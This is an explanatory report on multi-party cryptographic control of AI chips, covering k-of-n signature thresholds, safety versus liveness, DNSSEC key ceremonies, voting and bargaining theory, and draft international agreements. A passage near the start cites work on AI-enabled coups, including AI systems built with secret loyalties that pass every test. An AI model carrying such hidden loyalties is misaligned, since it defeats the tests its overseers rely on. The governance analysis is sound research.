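# The veto problem in multi-party control of AI compute

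## What is multi-party control of AI compute, and who would hold a veto?

Multi-party control of AI compute is a proposed way of governing the most powerful AI computers by letting them run only when several independent parties agree. AI compute means the specialized chips and data centers that companies use to train and run large AI models. The parties could be governments, regulators, auditors or rival companies. Each would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would start only after checking that enough keyholders had signed a permission. This is meant to stop any one government, company or official from using the machines alone. But any keyholder whose signature is required would hold a veto, because they could block a use that everyone else thinks legitimate. They might refuse to sign out of caution, rivalry or a wish for payment, or simply be slow to sign. No scheme of this kind governs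 frontier AI today, so the case for and against it rests on proposals, theory and experience with other institutions.

### Why control of the chips confers power

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to restrict. A large training run is detectable because it occupies thousands of chips in a big data center and draws a great deal of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them. Computing power is easy to measure. Finally, the supply chain is extremely narrow. At some steps a single company supplies everyone, whereas each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.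 Whoever controls a large share of the chips therefore has a strong say over which frontier models exist and how many copies of them run.

Controlling AI through compute has limits. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so anyone who obtains a leaked model can avoid much of this control. They also note that better algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware needed for a given ability.

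Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave two reasons for sharing control of a powerful AI system. First, rivals who expect others to shut them out of such a system will race to build their own. If they can share control of one system, they have less reason to race. Second, each group may be willing to risk public safety to advance its own agenda. Other groups share the danger but don't care about that agenda, so joint control should block risks that only one group wants to take. Both arguments are untested, and Critch and Krueger add that involving more groups can make coordination harder and blur who is responsible.

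A more recent motive is the fear that AI could help a few people seize a state. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI systems able to do these people's work would remove that check. Leaders could staff armies and ministries with AI loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test, or a few executives and officials could keep to themselves the strongest systems for weapons design, planning and hacking. Compute matters most in the last case, because the number of AI workers a group can command depends on the chips it can use. These risks are forecasts about systems well beyond the capabilities of those available in April 2025. Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders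 and disclose how they use their compute. Dividing control of the chips among several parties would apply the same idea to the hardware.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case that combines parts of published designs, a company wants to train a model on 50,000 chips, and five keyholders share control over the chips. The company is the operator, meaning it runs the machines and asks for permission.

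The operator starts by describing the run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build rule-checking into AI chips, covers a very exact description that lists every computation and data transfer in advance. A looser description might include the number of chips, the total computation, and digital fingerprints of the training data.

The keyholders examine the description, but their interests conflict with the operator's. They need enough detail to judge the risk, while the operator wants to protect trade secrets. If keyholders learn too little, they can only approve the run without understanding the risk or block it on suspicion. Sastry and colleagues suggest carefully limiting what is disclosed, and perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let the operator prove one claim about the run, such as that it stays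 under a size limit, without revealing anything else. They present this as a subject for research.

A keyholder who approves the description signs it digitally. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the operator later changes the description, the check fails.

Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs signatures from any k of the n keyholders. The idea goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which considers a company that signs its checks digitally. If every executive has a copy of the company's key, forgery is easy. Requiring all of them to sign every check is safe but inconvenient, so companies commonly ask for three signatures. If three of five keyholders must sign, it takes three refusals to block an action, but if all five must sign, each keyholder has a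 veto. Shamir warned that the veto power of each member "can paralyze the activities of the group".

Finally, the chips check the signatures. In the proposed designs, a small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer load the keyholders' public keys into this processor during assembly. In one version described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each guarantee processor must obtain a certificate from an outside approval system, along with the public keys of the chips it may contact, before chips can exchange data. Without these certificates, the 50,000 chips cannot form a cluster, and a single chip has far too little computing power for frontier training.

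During the run, the guarantee processor compares what the chip does with what the operator declared. Operators cannot describe every model's operations exactly in advance. In a "mixture of experts" model, for instance, the data determine which parts of the network are used, so nobody can list the operations beforehand. The processor would instead log operations as they occur and check the log against agreed limits. The keyholders would then be approving only those limits, and the processor would detect a breach only after some of the forbidden computation had taken place.

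The chips only count signatures, so a missing one has the same effect whether the keyholder has found a danger, wants a concession or has lost the key.

### What the keyholders sign, and who they are

The request above concerned a single training run. For this case, Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement among the states that produce advanced chips. The chips would begin a run only after all parties had approved it, so a refusal would stop only that project. The approval requirement would also make a smuggled chip useless to the smuggler.

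Keyholders might instead have to approve continued operation through an operating license, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid license, the chips slow down or stop, so a refusal affects everything running on them, including services people already depend on.

A veto over rule changes works differently from a veto over individual runs. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that enforce an updatable set of rules, with a group of "approvers" who must all sign each update. This favors the rules already in force. A new restriction passes only if everyone accepts it, so, as Aarne and Petrie observe, the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of caution for the whole system. When individual runs need unanimous approval, the most cautious or most obstructive keyholder sets that level. Unanimity can therefore make a scheme strict or lax, depending on what the keyholders vote on. This difference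 shrinks if rules expire and a refusal to renew them eventually halts the machines.

The proposals differ over who should hold the keys. For use within one country, Sastry and colleagues mention government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a small group of major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one seat. They also consider weighted voting, in which even large multinational companies might bargain for votes, but they doubt that a major state would accept it without enough votes to block new rules alone. Otherwise the other members could combine against that state, for example by passing a rule that slows the type of chip it relies on. This prediction is plausible, and if it is right, the strongest members would still hold vetoes under a scheme that formally used majority voting.

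Some vetoes would belong to parties who are not official keyholders. Many current chips run only firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) signed by the manufacturer, so unless the manufacturer gives up sole control of the signing key, it could block an update that every official keyholder had approved. Security measures can also create vetoes. Aarne and Petrie discuss a device that has two guarantee processors, one from each of two mutually suspicious blocs, and locks whenever their outputs disagree. Neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, but either can stop the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises the possibility of a vote among three processors, and acknowledges that using several may increase the risk of sabotage through a compromised one.

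### Safety and liveness

Computer science has had terms for this conflict since the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of property that a programmer must prove. A safety property means that something will not happen, such as a program putting a message into a storage area that is already full. A liveness property means that something must happen, such as the program eventually finishing. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

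*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. It treats one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it contains an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued so that the whole sequence satisfies it, which means the required event can still happen however long the wait has been. One of the paper's examples is "guaranteed service", the property that every request eventually succeeds. The paper also proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of a chip-control scheme will generally have both parts.

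For AI compute, safety means that a forbidden use never happens. Liveness means that a legitimate use eventually goes ahead, and in time to matter. The last few words are an addition to the formal concept, which has no deadline and would be satisfied by a permission that arrived twenty years late. (Strictly, a deadline is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since nothing that happens afterwards can undo a missed one.)

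Safety is easy to achieve on its own, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the programming newsletter Computer Things notes. A data center with the power off, for example, will never train a dangerous model. Safety and liveness also need different assumptions. Lamport's safety proofs hold even if one process runs forever and another never gets a turn, but he had to exclude such executions to prove liveness. Much the same is true when every keyholder must sign. Provided nobody can get around the chips' checks, safety needs only one keyholder to withhold a signature from the forbidden run, even by just not responding. Liveness needs every keyholder to respond and approve, which cryptography cannot guarantee because it depends on how people and governments behave.

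The veto problem is that withholding a signature, which ensures safety by blocking a forbidden use, also destroys liveness when it blocks a legitimate use.

Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of embracing the veto rather than treating it as a problem. AI development could have global and perhaps existential consequences, so one might hold that it should proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. On that view, a run that lacks someone's consent is not legitimate, and blocking it deprives no one of anything they were entitled to. The veto is a problem only if a use can be legitimate when a keyholder objects, since the objector may be bargaining, mistaken, or hostile. Aarne and Petrie seem to think it can, because the basic design they recommend includes a provision to prevent any one approver from holding the system hostage.

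### From shared passwords to a feasibility rating

In 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed a version called "shareable execution control" as one of 29 research directions in their report. Their simplest example was a computer that needs passwords from several users before it will run a program. They imagined two organizations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, that worry about each other's risk-taking and so trade some control over each other's use of a new AI technology. They warned that parties who doubt or disagree about whether a system is working properly may shut it down so often that it becomes useless and no longer worth sharing. They also warned that once society depends on a system, the ability to threaten a shutdown is itself dangerous. They wanted only highly secure and trustworthy institutions to have this ability, and wanted it to be revocable. Critch and Krueger saw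 the danger of surprise shutdowns as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden absence would cause widespread harm.

They left open whether a shutdown should need the agreement of every overseer or an order from just one. If one overseer's order is enough, each has a veto over operation. Requiring everyone to agree instead gives each a veto over stopping, so a single party can keep a system running that the rest think is dangerous.

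Sastry and colleagues proposed putting the control in the chips themselves, which would begin processing a workload only when all parties had signed it. They compared this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person, and thought it might be justified only in extreme scenarios. They also warned that splitting the "start switch" spreads power, because nobody can act alone, but could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto over technical advances. They pointed to other fields, where well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable progress, sometimes toward the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

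David Dalrymple, who originated the idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, imagined chips that automatically enforce jointly agreed rules without needing to report to any authority. Keyholders would not have to approve each run, and disagreements would concern only the rules. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of this are probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least in early versions. Schemes in which people must sign, and can therefore veto a run by refusing, are thus still under consideration.

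The technology for multi-party control is not close to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Multi-party cryptographic control of training runs has no prototype and is rated speculative, the lowest rating. Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses are rated one step higher, as needing research and development. Some of the building blocks are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has secret keys fused in at the factory and checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. But Nvidia designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud, and the features do not stop an owner who attacks the chip physically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also reports major technical challenges for tamper-proof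 chips that would be unable to run forbidden workloads. For on-chip metering, a related mechanism, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

Ansari also lists questions a working design would have to settle: how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when one does not respond. Better chips would help with the keys and the delay. The other two questions are political, and the designers would have to answer them before the chips could enforce anything.

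## Can any approval threshold prevent misuse without allowing obstruction?

Some published multi-party schemes require every keyholder to sign, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also allows approval by a majority of a set of governments. For a fixed group of keyholders, no threshold removes the risks of both misuse and obstruction. Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but obstruction easier. Adding keyholders can reduce both risks, but only if the keyholders' failures are independent, which is a hard condition for governments to meet.

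### How many failures a scheme can survive

Under a k-of-n rule, misuse requires k signatures, so the scheme prevents it as long as no more than k−1 keyholders would sign, whether because they were bribed or misled or because their keys were stolen. A legitimate request also requires k signatures, so a blocking coalition needs only n−k+1 keyholders who withhold theirs, for whatever reason.

A scheme that requires k of n signatures can tolerate k−1 bad signers and n−k refusers, and these add up to n−1 whatever the value of k. With five keyholders the total is four, and the choice of k only divides it between bad signers and refusers. Each extra signature required lets the scheme tolerate one more bad signer and one fewer refuser. If all five must sign, it tolerates four bad signers but no refusers.

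The same reasoning gives the minimum number of keyholders, n. The threshold k must be at least f+1 to prevent f bad signers from approving misuse by themselves, and at most n−b so that b refusers can't block a legitimate request. Both conditions can hold only if n ≥ f+b+1. A hostile keyholder might both sign misuses and refuse legitimate requests, and would then count toward both f and b. Tolerating two such keyholders requires a group of at least five, and a group of five needs a threshold of three.

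### Five keyholders who each fail one time in ten

These counts don't show how likely the failures are. For illustration, suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of signing any given misuse and a 10% chance of failing to sign any given legitimate request, independently of the others. Nobody has measured such rates for real keyholders, so only the pattern matters. The chance that a misuse passes is the chance that at least k of the five sign it:

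P(misuse passes) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(5−i), for i from k to 5

The chance that a legitimate request fails has the same form, but the sum starts at 5−k+1, the number of refusals needed to block the request.

| Signatures required | Bad signers survived | Refusers survived | Chance a misuse passes | Chance a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
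| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimous approval seems to prevent almost all misuse, but it also blocks two in five legitimate requests, even though each keyholder is reliable 90% of the time.

Whether requiring another signature is worthwhile depends on how much worse a misuse is than a blocked use. Going from four signatures to five stops 45 more misuses per 100,000 attempts but blocks about 32,800 more legitimate requests per 100,000. If there are equally many requests of each kind, four signatures are better than three once a misuse does more than 9 times as much harm as a blocked use, and five are better than four once it does more than about 730 times as much. Attempted misuses are presumably much rarer than honest requests, which raises both thresholds. With 100 honest requests for every attempted misuse, the fifth signature is worthwhile only if a misuse is at least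 about 73,000 times as bad as a blocked use.

Someone who thinks a single misuse could kill millions of people might accept even that figure. But the calculation leaves out that refusing so much honest work gives operators a strong reason to look for chips outside the system.

A larger group lowers the risks of both obstruction and misuse. If six of nine keyholders must sign, with the same 10% failure rates, 0.83% of legitimate requests fail, about the same as with three of five. The chance that a misuse passes falls to 0.0064%, more than 100 times lower. If failures were independent, designers could make both risks as small as they liked by adding keyholders.

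### When keyholders fail together

Real keyholders share allies, suppliers and power grids. Suppose three of the five belong to one alliance and always decide together, with the same 10% chance of a wrong decision. If three signatures are enough, the alliance can approve a misuse or block a legitimate request alone, so both risks are 10%, compared with 0.86% if all five decided independently. If four must sign, the risk of misuse rises from 0.046% to 1.9%. Under unanimity it rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. But because the allies refuse the same requests, unanimity blocks 27% of legitimate requests instead of 41%.

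A fault that affects every keyholder is worse, because no threshold protects against it. If all five keyholders buy signing devices from one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker can exploit a flaw to forge every signature, the risk of misuse is at least 1% even under unanimity, a thousand times the figure in the table. Similarly, if there is a 1% chance of an outage that cuts off all the keyholders, the risk of blocking is at least 1%, even when a single signature is enough for approval.

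The internet already depends on a k-of-n system with this weakness. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and a cryptographic key at its root lets computers check that the answers are genuine. Anyone who controlled this key could forge answers, so ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, divides access to it. At each of two sites, seven volunteers from outside ICANN hold keys to safe-deposit boxes, and at least three of them normally take part when staff use the root key. The system can therefore tolerate two bad keyholders and four absent ones. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes a livestreamed ceremony of a few hours in which everyone present checks each step.

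On February 11, 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that one of the two safes would not open. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants, some of whom had already flown in, that the event might have to move to the duplicate site in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). Davies announced on February 15 that the safe was open, and the rescheduled start was about three days late. IANA stated in its official notice, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), that the key was never at risk. No keyholder had refused anything, but they all depended on the same lock, so the system lost liveness for three days while remaining safe.

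The next ceremony was in April, when the pandemic kept all the keyholders at home. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet, Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*. Parts of the internet could have stopped working in July. Four keyholders therefore sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register reported that the ceremony covered the next nine months instead of the usual three. This kept the system running, but only by giving one organization's staff the keys of four independent people.

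The ceremonies are good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about obstruction. Keyholders have nothing to gain by refusing a routine signature, and each ceremony covers months of operation, so a three-day delay does no damage. Governments deciding whether a rival may train a new model could gain by refusing or delaying.

### Buchanan and Tullock's optimum

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied the general problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by asking how much agreement a person would want a group to require if they did not yet know which side of future votes they would be on. Such a person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses the person expects from decisions that others make against their interests. These fall as the required number of votes rises and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would harm them.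 Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the required number of votes, most steeply near unanimity, where each person's consent becomes indispensable and therefore worth bargaining over.

The best threshold is the one that minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Below it, requiring another vote reduces external costs by more than it raises decision costs, and above it the reverse is true. The best threshold need not be the same for every decision, so a group might sensibly require five signatures for a very dangerous training run and two for a routine one. Hoffer and Niederjohn, who ran an experiment in which groups could choose any rule from a single leader's decision to unanimity, note that the large literature built on this model concentrates on simple majority and unanimity. The intermediate thresholds that matter most for AI compute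 have received less attention.

The five-keyholder example is a crude version of the same calculation, with blocked requests as a proxy for decision costs. A fuller version would also count the weeks spent negotiating requests that eventually succeed, which would favor a somewhat lower threshold.

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, unanimity protects everyone because everyone affected has a vote. That condition does not hold for AI compute. If five governments hold the keys, all five can agree to a run that endangers the rest of the world, and a higher threshold protects outsiders only to the extent that some keyholder shares their interests.

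Unanimity also protects voters only if they can tell whether a proposal is good for them. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) points out that when voters are sure of their preferences, a group that requires unanimity adopts only changes that leave no member worse off. Keyholders with an incomplete description of a training run will often be unsure whether they want it to proceed.

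### When keyholders are unsure what they are approving

Under uncertainty, requiring unanimity can make people less careful about their own vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) proved this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. In their model, strategic jurors can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals under unanimity, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict the innocent. This is surprising because requiring every juror to agree seems like an obvious safeguard against wrongful convictions.

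The same argument applies to keyholders if signing replaces voting to convict. Suppose nine keyholders all want to approve safe runs and stop dangerous ones. Half of the proposed runs are dangerous, and each keyholder privately runs a test that is right 70% of the time. One keyholder's test indicates danger. Under unanimity, her decision matters only if the other eight sign, since otherwise the run is already blocked. She should therefore decide as if all eight have signed. If they sign only after a favorable test, there are eight favorable results against her unfavorable one, and the odds are about 377 to 1 that the run is safe, so she should ignore her own test and sign.

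But every other keyholder can reason the same way, and then the signatures no longer reveal what the tests found. In the model's equilibrium, a keyholder with an unfavorable test signs 77% of the time. A rule requiring all nine signatures then approves 20% of dangerous runs and blocks 48% of safe ones. In this case, simple majority rule approves only 10% of dangerous runs and also blocks fewer safe ones.

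In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of doubt, found that people do vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

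Bouton and colleagues tested the nine-person case with students at the University of Bonn. A computer secretly picked a red or a blue jar, each student saw one ball from it, and groups of nine voted on which jar it was. Everyone in a group earned more if the group was right. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. In the main version, where 70% of the balls matched the jar's color, groups were wrong 38.3% of the time under unanimity and 12.3% under majority rule over the second half of the rounds.

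The extra errors came from students rejecting blue when blue was right, which corresponds to blocking a safe run. Students who saw a red ball vetoed blue 47% of the time, well above the rate in the model, so wrongful approvals were rare. The experiments therefore mostly support the ordinary worry that unanimity blocks too much, and give much less support to the theoretical worry that it approves too much.

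Unanimity did better than majority rule when a single warning was strong evidence. In another version, 1% of the balls in the blue jar and 30% of those in the red jar were red, so anyone who saw a red ball could be nearly certain the jar was the red one. Groups were then wrong 10.0% of the time under unanimity and 29.3% under majority rule, because a majority could outvote the one person who had seen a red ball. This is an argument for giving each keyholder a veto if one of them might find something close to proof that a run is for building a weapon.

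Bouton and colleagues also tried a rule that combines the two. Each student could vote for blue, vote for red, or veto blue, and blue won if it had a majority and nobody vetoed it. The error rate was 12.7% with the ordinary signals, about as good as majority rule, and 13.3% with the lopsided ones, not significantly different from unanimity. This rule lets someone with a mild doubt vote no without blocking the decision. To support it, chips would need to recognize a separate veto message, not just count signatures. Changing the labels on the options also significantly affected the results, even when the rule stayed the same.

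These results probably make every rule with a veto look better than it is, because the students all wanted the same outcome, while a rival government could use its veto for reasons unrelated to danger. On the other hand, keyholders could talk to one another, which the students could not do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial, there are conditions in which honest voting is the best strategy and unanimity outperforms every other rule. A blocked training request resembles a mistrial because the operator can usually revise it and try again.

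### Thresholds in two draft agreements

Two recent drafts are specific enough to test. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organization founded in 1964, and expects many of the details to be wrong.

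Votes would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. That appears to include whether a member may do very large training runs of its own, since this isn't on the list of major decisions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

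We first assume that all the equity carries votes. The United States can then block any major decision alone, because everyone else together has only 48%. Any four founders can also block, because only five would remain. If the United States and all eight other founders agree but nobody else does, they have 67%, just above the required 66.7%. If a founder with an average share of about 1.9% dropped out, the rest would fall short and need votes from other countries. Even a small founder could therefore have a veto on a question that divides the founders from everyone else.

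That assumption fails if companies invest, because they can own equity under the plan but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. The founders' test would be the only remaining check, but the draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, a large enough sale of shares to companies would let the United States deploy models, release weights and amend the treaty by itself. The omission looks like an oversight, but it is serious because the plan is meant to prevent any single country from controlling the technology.

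The founders' test also has a problem with alliances. The plan would use the same six-of-nine rule to guard the model weights, by encrypting them and giving each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. On paper, five bad signers could not unlock the weights, and three refusers could not stop the others from doing so. But five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and if they acted together, they would need only one more founder to unlock the weights. With the illustrative 10% rates, treating the five as one decision-maker raises the chance of misuse from 0.0064% to 3.4%.

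The original Intelsat had a safer formula. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it forever, while the American veto never lapsed. Because the extra votes had to come from other members, the United States could not have made any of these decisions alone, however the shares were distributed. Members made most decisions unanimously, so there is little evidence of how the thresholds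 worked when members disagreed.

The other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require two rivals to agree. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computational operations and leave those below 10^22 alone. For runs in between, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began. Either side could withhold approval or demand changes, and the text doesn't restrict their reasons.

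This is a two-of-two threshold, so one bad signer can't approve a misuse alone, but either signer can block a legitimate request. If each signer independently failed 10% of the time, 1% of misuses would pass and 19% of legitimate requests would fail. In practice, the first figure would probably be lower and the second higher. The United States and China are unlikely to conspire in a misuse, so two rivals may offer better protection against it than a larger group of allies. But rivalry is also a reason to refuse, and inspectors would probably withhold approval more often than accidents and honest doubts would explain.

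Scher and colleagues limit the damage a veto can do by leaving many uses outside the inspectors' control. People could go on running existing models, small training runs would need no permission, and a technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. A veto would therefore block a new medium-sized model but would not shut down services already in use. A veto also prevents less harm than the stakes of the agreement suggest, because the agreement bans the largest runs outright. Scher and colleagues describe models trained with around 10^22 operations as apparently innocuous so far, which makes it hard to argue that a misuse at that level outweighs hundreds of blocked projects. The case for two vetoes is stronger for the largest runs that still need approval.

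The same two countries would initially form the council that governs the agreement. All its proactive decisions would need consensus, and without it the existing rules would stand. Each member could also veto decisions of the technical body. Like other vetoes over rule changes, these could leave the scheme too lax. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI ability to a third each year. They would restrict research to slow this trend, but if it continued, the limit of 10^24 would have to fall to keep the same models out of reach. Either country could block any reduction except a temporary emergency one. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can adapt quickly. If each member independently had a 10% chance of refusing a sensible change, a council of two would block 19% of such changes, and a council of nine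 would block 61%.

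## What can a keyholder gain by refusing consent?

The calculations so far have treated refusal as an accident with a one-in-ten chance for each keyholder. But if a run can't start without a keyholder's signature, the keyholder can also refuse deliberately to get something in return. How much it can get depends mainly on whether the operator could do without that signature and on who loses more by waiting. Some keyholders may want the delay itself, and then no offer will satisfy them. Nobody has yet observed keyholders bargaining over AI compute, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory and laboratory experiments. This bargaining power is not purely a flaw in the veto, because the rules that stop a keyholder from demanding something for its consent also let everyone else ignore its refusal.

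### Sharing out the value of one run

Suppose a training run is worth $100 million to its operator and needs the signatures of all four keyholders. None of the keyholders objects to the run. If any of the five parties drops out, the run doesn't happen and everyone gets nothing. In that respect, the operator, which designed the model and pays for the chips, is in no better position than a keyholder that contributes only a signature. If all five bargain equally well, each gets $20 million, so the keyholders collect $80 million in total.

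Economists use the term "holdout" for a party that withholds consent to be paid for it. An equal split of the gains assumes that the keyholders are equally skilled at bargaining. Any other split that leaves no keyholder with a loss would be just as stable, since no smaller group can start the run and do better on its own.

If the run goes ahead, the payments only move money from the operator to the keyholders, but the prospect of paying can stop a worthwhile run from happening. Suppose the operator must spend 60 on data and engineering before it can ask for signatures, and the run would still produce a net gain of 40. Once the operator has spent the 60, the parties bargain over the full 100, so the operator receives 20 and is 40 worse off than if it had never started. An operator that foresees this won't prepare the run. If the parties settled the price before the operator spent anything,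 they would divide the net gain of 40, and each would get 8.

Payment also weakens safety. A keyholder that is used to selling its signature for harmless runs may sell it for a harmful one too.

### What a spare keyholder does to the price

If a scheme that requires four signatures adds a fifth keyholder without requiring a fifth signature, it can still survive three bad signers, but no single keyholder is indispensable any longer.

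In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group of participants could improve on by acting without the rest. The operator and any four of the five keyholders can carry out the run and share the whole 100, so in any core division those five parties must already receive at least 100 between them. That leaves nothing for the remaining keyholder. Because any keyholder could be the one left out, every keyholder gets zero and the operator keeps everything. In practice, keyholders would reach this result by undercutting each other. If four keyholders ask for 20 each, the one left over offers to sign for 15, and the keyholder it displaces then offers to sign for 10.

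Adding a spare keyholder slightly reduces safety. At the 10% failure rate used earlier, the chance that a misuse passes rises from 0.01% when all four keyholders must consent to 0.046% when four of five must.

A price of zero is an extreme prediction. The Shapley value, another standard way to divide joint gains, pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. It gives the operator 33 and each of the five keyholders 13, compared with 20 each when there were four keyholders and all had a veto. Under both methods, a spare keyholder lowers the price, though by different amounts.

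Both results assume that the keyholders compete. If two of the five agree to sign together or not at all, the other three can't supply four signatures. The pair is then a blocking coalition, as indispensable as a single keyholder with a veto. In the core, the other three still get nothing, while the operator and the pair may divide the 100 in any way. If the operator and the pair bargain as equals, the pair gets 50, or 25 per member, which is more than the 20 each keyholder received when all four had vetoes.

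Such a pair is hard to sustain because the operator can offer one member 30 to sign along with the three outsiders, who would accept almost nothing. That member gains 5, and the operator keeps nearly 70 instead of 50. An alliance of governments would probably resist this offer better than a pair of companies, because allies deal with each other on other matters and can punish a defector. Spare keyholders therefore protect an operator from holdouts only if they are independent of one another, the same condition that limited their value against misuse.

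### Patience, and rivals who want the delay

So far nobody has been in a hurry. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of bargaining in which time matters. Two parties take turns to propose a division, and every rejected offer costs both of them a round of waiting. After one round, a gain is worth only a fraction d₁ of its original value to the operator and d₂ to the keyholder. Let x be the operator's share when it makes the offer, and y the keyholder's share when the keyholder makes it. Whoever makes the offer must give the other side just as much as it could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later:

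x = 1 − d₂y and y = 1 − d₁x, so x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, an operator that makes the first offer gets 53% of that value. If delay reduces it by 10% for the operator but only 1% for the keyholder, the operator gets 9%. In the model, the two sides still agree at once because both can foresee how waiting would end, so the keyholder gets its 91% without having to wait. An AI developer with idle chips and close competitors loses something every week that a foreign ministry delays its consent, while the ministry loses almost nothing.

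A party can also gain from having less to lose if the talks fail. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, studied groups in which each member has a fallback, the payoff it receives if negotiations break down. Under unanimity, each member can expect its own fallback plus an equal share of whatever the agreement adds to the sum of all the fallbacks.

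Suppose one of the four keyholders with vetoes is a rival government that is behind in AI, and stopping the run is worth 30 to it. An agreement then adds only 70 to what the parties would have had anyway. Each of the five parties gets 14 of that, so the rival ends up with 44. If stopping the run is worth more than 100 to the rival, there is nothing left to share, and no division of the run's earnings would be enough to get the rival to sign. This may well be the usual case between states that compete for a military lead, since what a rival fears losing may be unrelated to what the run would earn.

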